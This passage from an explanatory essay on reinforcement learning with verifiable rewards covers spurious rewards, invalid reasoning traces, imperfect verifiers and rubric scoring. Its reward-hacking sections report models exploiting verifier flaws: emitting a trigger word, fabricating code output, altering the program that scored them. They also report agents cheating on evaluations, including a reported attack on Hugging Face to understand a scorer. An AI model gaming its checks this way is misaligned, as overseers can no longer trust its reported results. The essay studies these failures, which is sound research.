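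Most standard training is of this kind. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, on a set of competition problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Early in training, the model began to solve a noticeable share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Some of the apparent gain on individual problems could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the rise in pass@256,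 which was measured across whole benchmarks.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting findings. The researchers first studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control everything it had seen. Some digits were common in its early training and others were rare. Reward training on the common digits reduced the range of digits the network could recognise within a given number of tries. Reward training on the rare digits widened that range at first, then narrowed it as the network forgot the common ones.

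They found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what the model could solve, but prolonged training on them made it worse at easy ones. The gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting can hide them in mathematics, which base models already know well. This explains ProRL's mixed results and is consistent with Yue's measurements.

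*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, from inside the model. It tracked features, which are patterns of activity linked to particular kinds of reasoning, and identified 13 that were nearly inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. The paper treats them as behaviours that RLVR built from scratch. But a feature could also average near zero because the base model used it very rarely, and a large *k* would pick up such rare use, so the finding doesn't settle the argument.

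Yue and colleagues' measurements have held up better than their strongest conclusion. Standard RLVR on familiar mathematics does seem to be mostly sharpening, but the claim that it adds nothing looks too strong, because aiming the training at unsolved problems can extend what a model solves. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest systems may differ. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Its base model seems very unlikely to have found that proof in 256 tries, but outsiders can't test this because OpenAI keeps the model's inner workings secret.

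Whether a user should choose a model for wide coverage or high accuracy depends on whether they have a verifier. A user with a verifier can sample 256 answers from a base model and keep whichever it accepts. Sharpening is most useful to people who can't check the result, because they get a single answer, can't tell whether another would have been better, and so depend on the model's pass@1.

### Training on coin tosses

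Kambhampati argues that training compiles a verifier's judgements into the model. If so, training with a verifier that provides no information should not improve the model. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by giving rewards at random, for formatting alone, or for wrong answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so almost three-quarters of the improvement apparently needed no verifier. But the Llama and OLMo2 model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

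There are at least three explanations. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If a model already chooses a token 90% of the time, a 20% upper limit on change never applies, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The lower limit still applies, so clipping can stop random rewards from pushing a common token far down without stopping them from pushing it up. Over many updates, this would strengthen the model's existing habits, and Qwen had a useful habit of working through mathematics in the style of computer code.

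Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a benchmark it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards cause the model to retrieve memorised answers.

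The third explanation is based on the strength of the starting model. Its proponents argue that the clipping effect is too small to provide a training signal, and report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the variety of the model's output. It also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in the scores measured before training.

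More recent work suggests that the prompt contributes too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction can elicit useful behaviour for training to reinforce, even without a meaningful question or reward.

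The causes are still disputed, so when a model improves after training against a verifier for a new domain, the verifier may have had little to do with the improvement. A convincing test would compare the model with a second one trained on random rewards, using questions written after both models' original training data was collected.

### Right answers with invalid working

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake, then a second that cancels it, and reaches the right total, GRPO makes both mistakes more likely because every token in the response gets the same advantage.

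Checking whether this does real harm is difficult, because reasoning models write pages of free-form prose that no program can check. Kambhampati's group avoided the problem by using mazes. A*, a classical path-finding algorithm, keeps a log of the squares it has examined and those it still has to examine. The group trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes paired with A*'s log and the path it found. A program could then check both the log that the model wrote and the path that followed.

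Kambhampati and colleagues report only a loose connection between valid logs and correct paths in a 2026 position paper on "intermediate tokens", their neutral term for what a model writes before its answer. Models often found a correct path after writing an invalid log, especially in mazes unlike those in training. The group then trained models on mazes paired with logs from different mazes. These models did as well as the original ones or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs, which suggests that the consistency of the training data mattered more than the correctness of the logs.

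GRPO made the paths more accurate but did not necessarily make the logs more valid. In the model trained on swapped logs, accuracy rose while validity remained very low. Given what the reward measured, there was no reason to expect validity to improve.

The group also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in words, using examples with correct final answers and either correct or incorrect intermediate steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better.

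Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens help the model without necessarily meaning anything to a reader. They suggest treating these tokens as additions to the prompt. For a task *T*, adding certain extra text *PA* to the prompt may make the model more likely to solve the task. Training teaches the model to write that text for itself, and the text need not be a valid argument or even be in a human language. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared producing these tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory.

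Other groups have reported similar results. Quanta describes work in which strings of dots could replace written reasoning, and a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how much a model's answer changes when its working is cut short and whether a second model can infer the answer from the working alone. It concludes that outcome rewards are not enough to secure either property, and it experiments with rewarding them directly.

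The length of the working is also a poor guide. DeepSeek presented R1's increasingly long outputs as a sign that it was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group attributes the growth partly to how training spreads one final reward evenly over all the tokens. DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 incurs a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

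Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses last summer's critical papers. He told Quanta that Apple's results, which reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models, were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models he considers obsolete, and said the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onwards. That is a fair challenge to claims about what models can solve, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning scores show how quickly such claims can become outdated. But Apple's paper was about accuracy on increasingly hard puzzles. His reply doesn't refute the maze experiments, because a newer model that solves those puzzles could still do so through invalid steps.

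Those experiments are limited because they used models trained to imitate one algorithm's log, which is very different from a large model writing in ordinary language. Researchers who spoke to Quanta acknowledged that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to school mathematics problems and found that, for nearly every problem, at least one of many attempts had valid working. The evidence shows that outcome rewards don't guarantee valid working, but it doesn't show how often the best current models produce invalid working.

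Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons like a human, and invited people to read the chain of thought behind its solution to the open mathematics problem. Quanta notes that OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another model. Mathematicians don't need the original chain of thought to judge the result, because they can check the steps in the proof itself.

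A reader can check much less in a warehouse memo. Someone who can't tell whether the recommendation is right will be tempted to judge it by whether the model's reasoning sounds sensible. Kambhampati's group studied people who had no independent way to check a model's answers. Showing them the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them trust the answers more, whether or not the answers were correct. In another of the group's studies, R1's long reasoning traces were the most useful for training a smaller model, but people rated them the least interpretable. The group concludes that trust has to come from verifying the solution itself.

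### Does the skill carry over?

If training on tasks that a program can mark made models better at everything else, the lack of a program that can check a memo would matter much less. In his 2025 post *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that developers can directly optimise a model for tasks they can verify. He said progress on other tasks has to come from generalisation, which he described as something to hope for, or from weaker methods such as imitation.

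In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that imitation is weaker than using a verifier. On the same budget, they compared training a model to copy successful solutions with using a verifier's rewards to guide learning or search. They proved that the verifier-based method does better under certain conditions, and that its lead grows as the solutions get longer.

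The main condition is that the model's correct solutions vary a lot in length and style. A model that learns by copying has to reproduce all that variety, including long detours that happened to reach the right answer, while a model that learns from rewards only has to find some way of being right. The proof also assumes that the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing answers well above its average. This assumption is related to the zero-advantage problem, since training with a verifier does little for a model whose answers are all equally bad.

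Setlur and colleagues' proof is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends a model's abilities. In distillation, a stronger teacher supplies solutions that the student could not have found, whereas Setlur and colleagues compared methods on a fixed budget. Their argument is discouraging for memos, however, because a firm may have many good past memos to imitate, but the theory suggests that a model trained on them would fall behind one that had a reliable checker.

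Huan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 20 open models that had improved at mathematics and found that most did not transfer the improvement to other kinds of task. They also ran controlled experiments using only mathematics. According to the summary in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reinforcement learning preserved or improved several non-mathematical abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies written solutions. The training method therefore seems to matter as well as the subject, although preserving an ability is a much weaker result than improving it.

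Among the newer work, the best evidence for transfer comes from puzzles. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent puzzle types and write two programs for each, one to generate examples and one to check answers. In a typical puzzle, the solver must find the route across a grid of numbers with the lowest total. The researchers started from about 100 topics and kept 418 puzzle types after removing those that were badly specified, trivial or impossible. They then used the checkers' verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,000 examples.

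The model improved at mathematics, although its training included no mathematics problems as such. Its score on a set of school problems rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, and on a hard competition from 9.8% to 14.0%. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. The Big-Bench Hard result is weaker evidence of transfer, because a language model generated many of the puzzle topics from sample problems in that collection.

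He and colleagues also compared training with their checkers to training with a language model's own solutions as the answer key. The checkers raised the Big-Bench Hard score by 14% in relative terms, compared with 4% for the model-written solutions. One reason may be that a language model can write a program that grades answers to problems the model can't reliably solve.

The spurious-rewards episode is a reason for some caution about a Qwen model's gains on well-known mathematics benchmarks. He and colleagues checked for overlap between their puzzles and the mathematics tests, but that can't rule out that the starting model had already seen the tests. Even if the gains are real, they show skill transferring from one kind of checkable task to another. Arithmetic and grid puzzles both reward careful step-by-step work towards a single definite answer, which is a different kind of work from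 deciding which facts belong in a memo.

The evidence against broad transfer comes from tasks closer to that kind. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which the step-by-step reasoning that models learned through RLVR helped much less with general question answering than with verifiable reasoning. It also cites Alam and Rastogi (2025), who found that improvements on some optimisation problems could come from superficial shortcuts. Such shortcuts are unlikely to help with other kinds of problems.

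On balance, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to help with other checkable reasoning tasks and to harm other abilities less than imitation does. The evidence that it improves open-ended judgement is much weaker. Better tests are hard to design because a researcher who wants to know whether training on mathematics improved a model's memos has no program to mark them. People or another language model must do it, and the result can be only as reliable as their judgements.

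## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Anyone who trains a model to write memos has to use a verifier that is sometimes wrong. The problem is milder in mathematics and code. Most measurements of the damage from verifier errors come from those fields, because researchers there can often check which answers were right.

Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the true-positive rate, *t*, is the share of right answers that it accepts. A sound verifier has a false-positive rate of zero.

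### How many accepted answers are right

Let *p* be the generator's solve rate, the chance that any one answer is right. Out of a large batch, the verifier accepts a fraction *pt* that are right and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on how often the model is right. When the model is right 10% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 69% of what it accepts is right. When the model is right 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, and the share falls to 17%.

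| Solve rate | 5% of wrong answers accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

People most need a verifier on problems that the generator usually gets wrong, but on those problems the verifier can accept very few wrong answers. If the generator is right 1% of the time, the verifier can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers for 90% of accepted answers to be right.

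Hard problems can also lower the true-positive rate. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes one verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. At a 1% solve rate, rejecting half the correct responses would cut the 17% in the example to about 9%.

### Sampling until something passes

More attempts don't fix this. At a 1% solve rate, a loop that samples until the verifier accepts something will run for about 17 attempts on average. It will almost certainly return an answer, but that answer will be wrong 83% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. Extra attempts therefore mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer, whereas with a sound verifier they could only replace it with a right one.

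On a mixed set of problems, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as sampling continues. Suppose the model solves half the problems in 50% of attempts and the other half in 1%, with the same verifier. After one attempt per problem, about 13% of the accepted answers are wrong. If sampling continues until every problem has an accepted answer, 44% are wrong, because the easy problems are finished early and the hard ones are resampled until the verifier accepts an answer, usually a wrong one.

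A second verifier would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Only 0.25% of wrong answers would then pass both, which would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%. But rerunning the same tests gives the same verdict, and judge models make many of the same errors.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave an early demonstration of these limits using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that come with a few tests each. The original tests acted as the verifier, and much larger test suites for the same problems then showed which accepted programs really worked. One faulty program was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

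Weaker models solved fewer problems, and a larger share of their programs that passed the tests were wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because that attempt was more likely to be correct than one of their programs that passed the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalize mistakes. If a right answer scores 1 and an accepted wrong answer scores −4, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

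The models in the study are old, and a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. A current model would solve nearly all of these problems at the first attempt. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies whenever a model rarely solves the problems it is given and the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

### Random errors in training

If a verifier's errors occur at random during training, right answers receive an average reward of *t* and wrong ones receive *f*, so the expected difference in reward is *t* − *f*. This difference is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.8 for one that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

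GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which slightly changes the size of the effect. If the model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, a perfect verifier gives right answers an advantage of +1.73 and wrong answers −0.58, a gap of 2.31. With the 90%/10% verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.458, so the expected gap in a large group is 0.8/0.458, or about 1.75. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but the signal is about a quarter weaker.

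*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out where this leads over a whole training run. In its model, wrong answers die out as long as *t* is greater than *f*. If the two are equal, the language model drifts, and if *f* is greater, wrong answers take over. Random errors therefore affect the speed of learning but not its direction, unless they are frequent enough to push *f* above *t*. In experiments on Python problems, the direction changed at *t* = *f*, as predicted.

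The reassuring half of that result assumes unlimited training. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained with *t* − *f* at 0.3 scored between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. The theory also doesn't account for why random rewards, for which *t* equals *f*, raised Qwen's mathematics scores. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that clipping limits this kind of argument.

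Their own experiments were fairly encouraging. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with verifier errors that affected whole groups of answers and changed each time. The model's average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free result at every error rate they tested up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They warn that the confidence intervals allow larger losses and that the results don't establish a generally safe error rate.

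Other results in *Checking the Checkers* suggest that we can't generalise much about the effects of verifier errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Training without clipping may have caused part of that loss.

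A verifier's errors can be corrected for if their rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *t* is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, an accepted answer earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The corrected rewards have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, which would cancel the correction.

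A second version of the correction needs only the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Cai and colleagues estimated that share by having a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule-based checker had rejected. On six mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 20.3% before training, 31.6% after training with the rule-based checker alone, and 33.7% with the correction added. Training with the small language model as the only verifier raised the Qwen model's average to 27.0%, but lowered a Llama model's score from 12.6% to 8.7%.

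Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on how an answer was formatted. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered the Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, whereas the simple theory would predict slow progress, since *t* − *f* was 0.35 even for the worse formats. The corrected versions reached 31% to 32%, although the errors no longer fitted the assumptions behind the corrections.

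### Reward hacking

When a verifier's errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern. If the verifier wrongly accepts answers with a certain feature, those answers get positive advantages and training makes the feature more common. The false-positive rate then rises even though the verifier hasn't changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes the verifier without doing the task the designer intended. This doesn't require any intention to cheat. Models can also satisfy a written rubric without doing the intended task.

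Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could compute the right answer to every sum, they could track true accuracy separately from the verifier's reward.

False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the model stopped using the format and then learned normally. False positives were more dangerous. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and their advantages were zero. Learning stopped before the model became accurate.

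Two other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", the model wrote code-like text that it couldn't run and made up the output. Training reinforced this habit along with the word because the two appeared together.

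The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and total collapse was possible even when that rate was very low. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers on one side of the right answer caused collapse, while one that accepted wrong answers on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors. This is probably because one-sided errors reward a model for drifting away from the right answer, while errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

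The damage in these experiments also depended on how common the feature was at first and how much extra reward it brought. When one of the planted errors worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

*Checking the Checkers* also collects cases in which nobody introduced the error on purpose. In one run with a language model as judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were reduced to a stock phrase that the judge accepted. Against another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed. Fixed programs can fail too. On a logic benchmark, the checker tested only whether the labels were right, and models learned to list labels instead of finding the rule behind them. In the most extreme case, a model that could alter the program that scored it reached a hacking rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of the problems.

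Not every persistent error has that result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with errors already present in MBPP's tests. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five repetitions. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using an extended suite of about 105 per task.

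The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the copy trained on them was only 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned rewards but failed the larger suite and found that about 48% were wrong. In many of the other cases, the error was in the larger suite. The share of wrong programs earning rewards did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs.

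The results probably differ from Egashira and colleagues' because of what the models could learn. Using a word that earns a reward on every question is a general strategy, whereas a gap in the tests for one programming task lets one particular bug earn a reward, and that bug is no use on the next task. Zhang's models were also very small and trained only briefly, and Zhang claims nothing about larger models or longer runs. A more capable model might find patterns across the gaps that these models missed.

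### Errors in tests that everyone uses

In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs faults in real open-source software, and a program runs tests on each repair. These tests sometimes reject correct repairs, though developers long treated them as an objective check. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked at the problems with the most failures, but it means that the verifier was wrong in many apparent failures. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

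The same tests also accept wrong repairs. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which an automated attacker searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model was asked to write better tests, but 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

When mathematics checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. One group re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, usually with an unexpected notation or format. Settings alone can greatly change the share of correct answers a checker accepts. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever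 the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval. Formal proof has a similar weakness, because people or models write the statements to be proved and can get them wrong. An audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 problems, including vacuous statements, whose proofs show nothing, and statements that are impossible to prove.

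These errors also affect claims about how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on whether it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures or successes. More computing power or more attempts would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from deciding what should count as success. METR also judged that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to understand the scoring program.

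### Learning a verifier that survives its generator

In domains without a checking program, developers can train a verifier on examples of good and bad work and measure its errors on fresh examples. The measured error rate holds only for the generator that produced those examples, so a low rate doesn't show that the verifier will be reliable with a different generator. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a strong one. The stronger generator made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot.

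Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem mathematically in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifier checks whether each step in a chain of reasoning follows from what came before. A learner chooses the verifier from a set of candidates, using chains in which an expert has marked the first faulty step. The theory assumes that one candidate is perfect.

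The easiest goal is a verifier that is wrong on no more than a small share, *ε*, of new chains from the same source. A candidate with a higher error rate than that has at most a (1 − *ε*)^*m* chance of getting through *m* examples without being caught. With *N* candidates, the learner can rule out all the bad ones with probability 1 − *δ* if it has

*m* = (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

examples. For a million candidates, a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, that is only about 370.

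This guarantee fails once the generator responds to the verdicts. If the verifier rejects a model's third step, the model will write a different one and keep trying until one passes. The chain that finally passes is no longer a random example, because the retries have in effect searched for something the verifier accepts. That search may have led to reasoning unlike anything the expert marked. Verifier-based training carries out the same search over thousands of updates.

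A stronger goal is what Balcan and colleagues call a "trustable" verifier, which for most problems accepts no faulty chain, wherever the chain came from. It can take almost as few examples to learn as the weaker kind if each problem has only a few acceptable solutions and an expert supplies them all. If there are many acceptable solutions and the learner sees just one per problem, learning to accept most correct chains and never a faulty one may take a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of candidates, something like a million instead of a few hundred.

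Long division by the school method is easy to verify because there is only one way to set it out, but a warehouse memo is harder because nobody can list every good one.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, look for a way around this problem. They drop the assumption that chains come from a fixed source, and let an expert correct the verifier as it works. They also count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, and set a limit on wrong acceptances. A limit of zero can be too strict, because in some cases allowing one more wrong acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. But they recommend keeping the limit tight, because a system can try again after rejecting a good step, but it builds on any bad step it accepts.

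Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each step right 20% of the time. Without a verifier, it gets the whole solution right about once in ten million attempts. With a verifier that makes no mistakes checking each step, and up to 20 tries per step, it succeeds 89% of the time. If the verifier still accepts every correct step but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, each accepted step has an 83% chance of being right, and only about 16% of finished solutions are right at every step.

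The expert's corrections have to cover the situations that the verifier itself creates. If a verifier learns only from records of the generator working with the expert, its rate of wrong acceptances can be many times higher than if the same number of examples had included those situations. One wrong rejection can be enough to cause this, because it can send the generator down a path that the expert would never have sent it down, where the generator may make a mistake that wasn't in the verifier's training examples. A firm that trains a memo verifier therefore needs the expert to mark more memos after the first batch, including ones the generator wrote in response to the verifier.

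Even then, the theory covers only errors that a reader can find in a particular step. Balcan and colleagues note that their verifiers don't check whether a chain makes progress towards solving the problem. A memo that doesn't mention that the supplier's contract ends in March may contain no faulty step.

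## Reference answers and rubrics written by people

Marking finished memos one at a time is a slow way for an expert to train a verifier. The expert can instead write down the right answer in advance, or list what a good answer must contain, and a language model can then compare each new answer with what the expert wrote. The expert supplies the knowledge, and comparing answers is easier for the model than judging them from scratch.

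### Matching a reference answer

Rule-based checkers often reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 4.9 N·m when the reference answer is the equivalent 4.9 J. For General-Reasoner, Ma and colleagues trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to recognise such matches. It writes out some reasoning before giving a verdict of true or false. It learned from answers and verdicts produced by Google's Gemini 2.0, which would have been too expensive to call on every answer during training.

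Ma and colleagues took their reference answers from the web, starting with about 5 million items from educational sites and question-and-answer forums. They dropped items with no human-written answer on the original page and used Gemini to pick out about 1 million questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini then attempted each question eight times. The researchers discarded the questions it always got right as too easy and those it always got wrong as probably garbled, which left about 230,000 questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. The filter for garbled questions also removes good questions with correct human answers if they are too hard for Gemini.

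Training on these questions raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 51.6% to 62.8%. The developer's instruction-tuned version scored 61.8% without extended reasoning, so the gain over ordinary post-training was small.

### Using the probability of the reference as the reward

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that does not use a model to compare answers with the reference. The model being trained writes its reasoning, and the training program then inserts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer at that point.

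Suppose the right answer is 6, and after a particular piece of reasoning the model would write 6 with probability 0.7. Ordinary RLVR samples one answer, so it gives that reasoning a reward of 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time. In general, if only one string counts as correct,

expected reward = Σ P(answer | question, reasoning) × [1 if answer = reference, else 0] = P(reference | question, reasoning)

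where the sum runs over every answer the model might write. The two methods therefore push the model in the same direction on average, but VeriFree's signal is less noisy. On MMLU-Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with Ma and colleagues' comparing model. The two methods were within about half a point of each other on smaller models.

The equation fails when there are several ways to write the answer. If the reference is 8/5 and the model is about to write 1.6, a good comparer would give it full reward, while VeriFree would give it almost none. Zhou and colleagues tried adding equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, which helped slightly.

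Answer length is a bigger obstacle because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of about 0.53, but a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10^−23. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product of the token probabilities with their average. In one example, the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, perhaps because of a synonym, makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the reference gets when the model writes no reasoning, so that the reward reflects what the reasoning contributed. When they used the likelihood of the whole sequence instead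 of the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and mathematics, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

They checked the reward against human graders on 50 general questions with eight responses each. A rule-based checker ranked a right response above a wrong one 61% of the time (counting ties as half), and Ma and colleagues' comparer did so 69% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* reports about 90% for RLPR.

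Yu, Ji and colleagues say their method has no length limit, but they trained on questions with short answers from Ma and colleagues' collection. A two-page reference memo would be a much harder test. The method scores each word of the reference given the words before it. In long prose, those earlier words make the next one much easier to predict, so the model's reasoning would probably have little effect on the average score. The method would also give a low reward to a sound memo that presented its argument in a different order or made an equally defensible case for renting space. *DARL* (2026) is a later attempt to let this kind of training accept more varied answers.

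A model trained to compare answers has the same difficulty with memos, because testing for equivalence requires a single settled answer. When good answers can differ, the expert has to describe what they should have in common.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria. For the warehouse memo, an expert might write three:

- compares the cost of a second warehouse with the cost of extending the first (weight 5)
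- uses figures that match the current accounts (weight 3)
- states what would change the recommendation (weight 2)

A judge model decides whether the memo meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A memo that misses only the last criterion scores (5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 2), or 0.8. If it also fails to mention that the supplier's contract ends in March, it still scores 0.8, because no criterion covers contracts. An invented claim about the local property market would not lower the score either.

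RLVR is rubric-based training with a single criterion, that the answer is correct. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics training in which rubrics penalise spurious reasoning steps that an outcome reward would not penalise.

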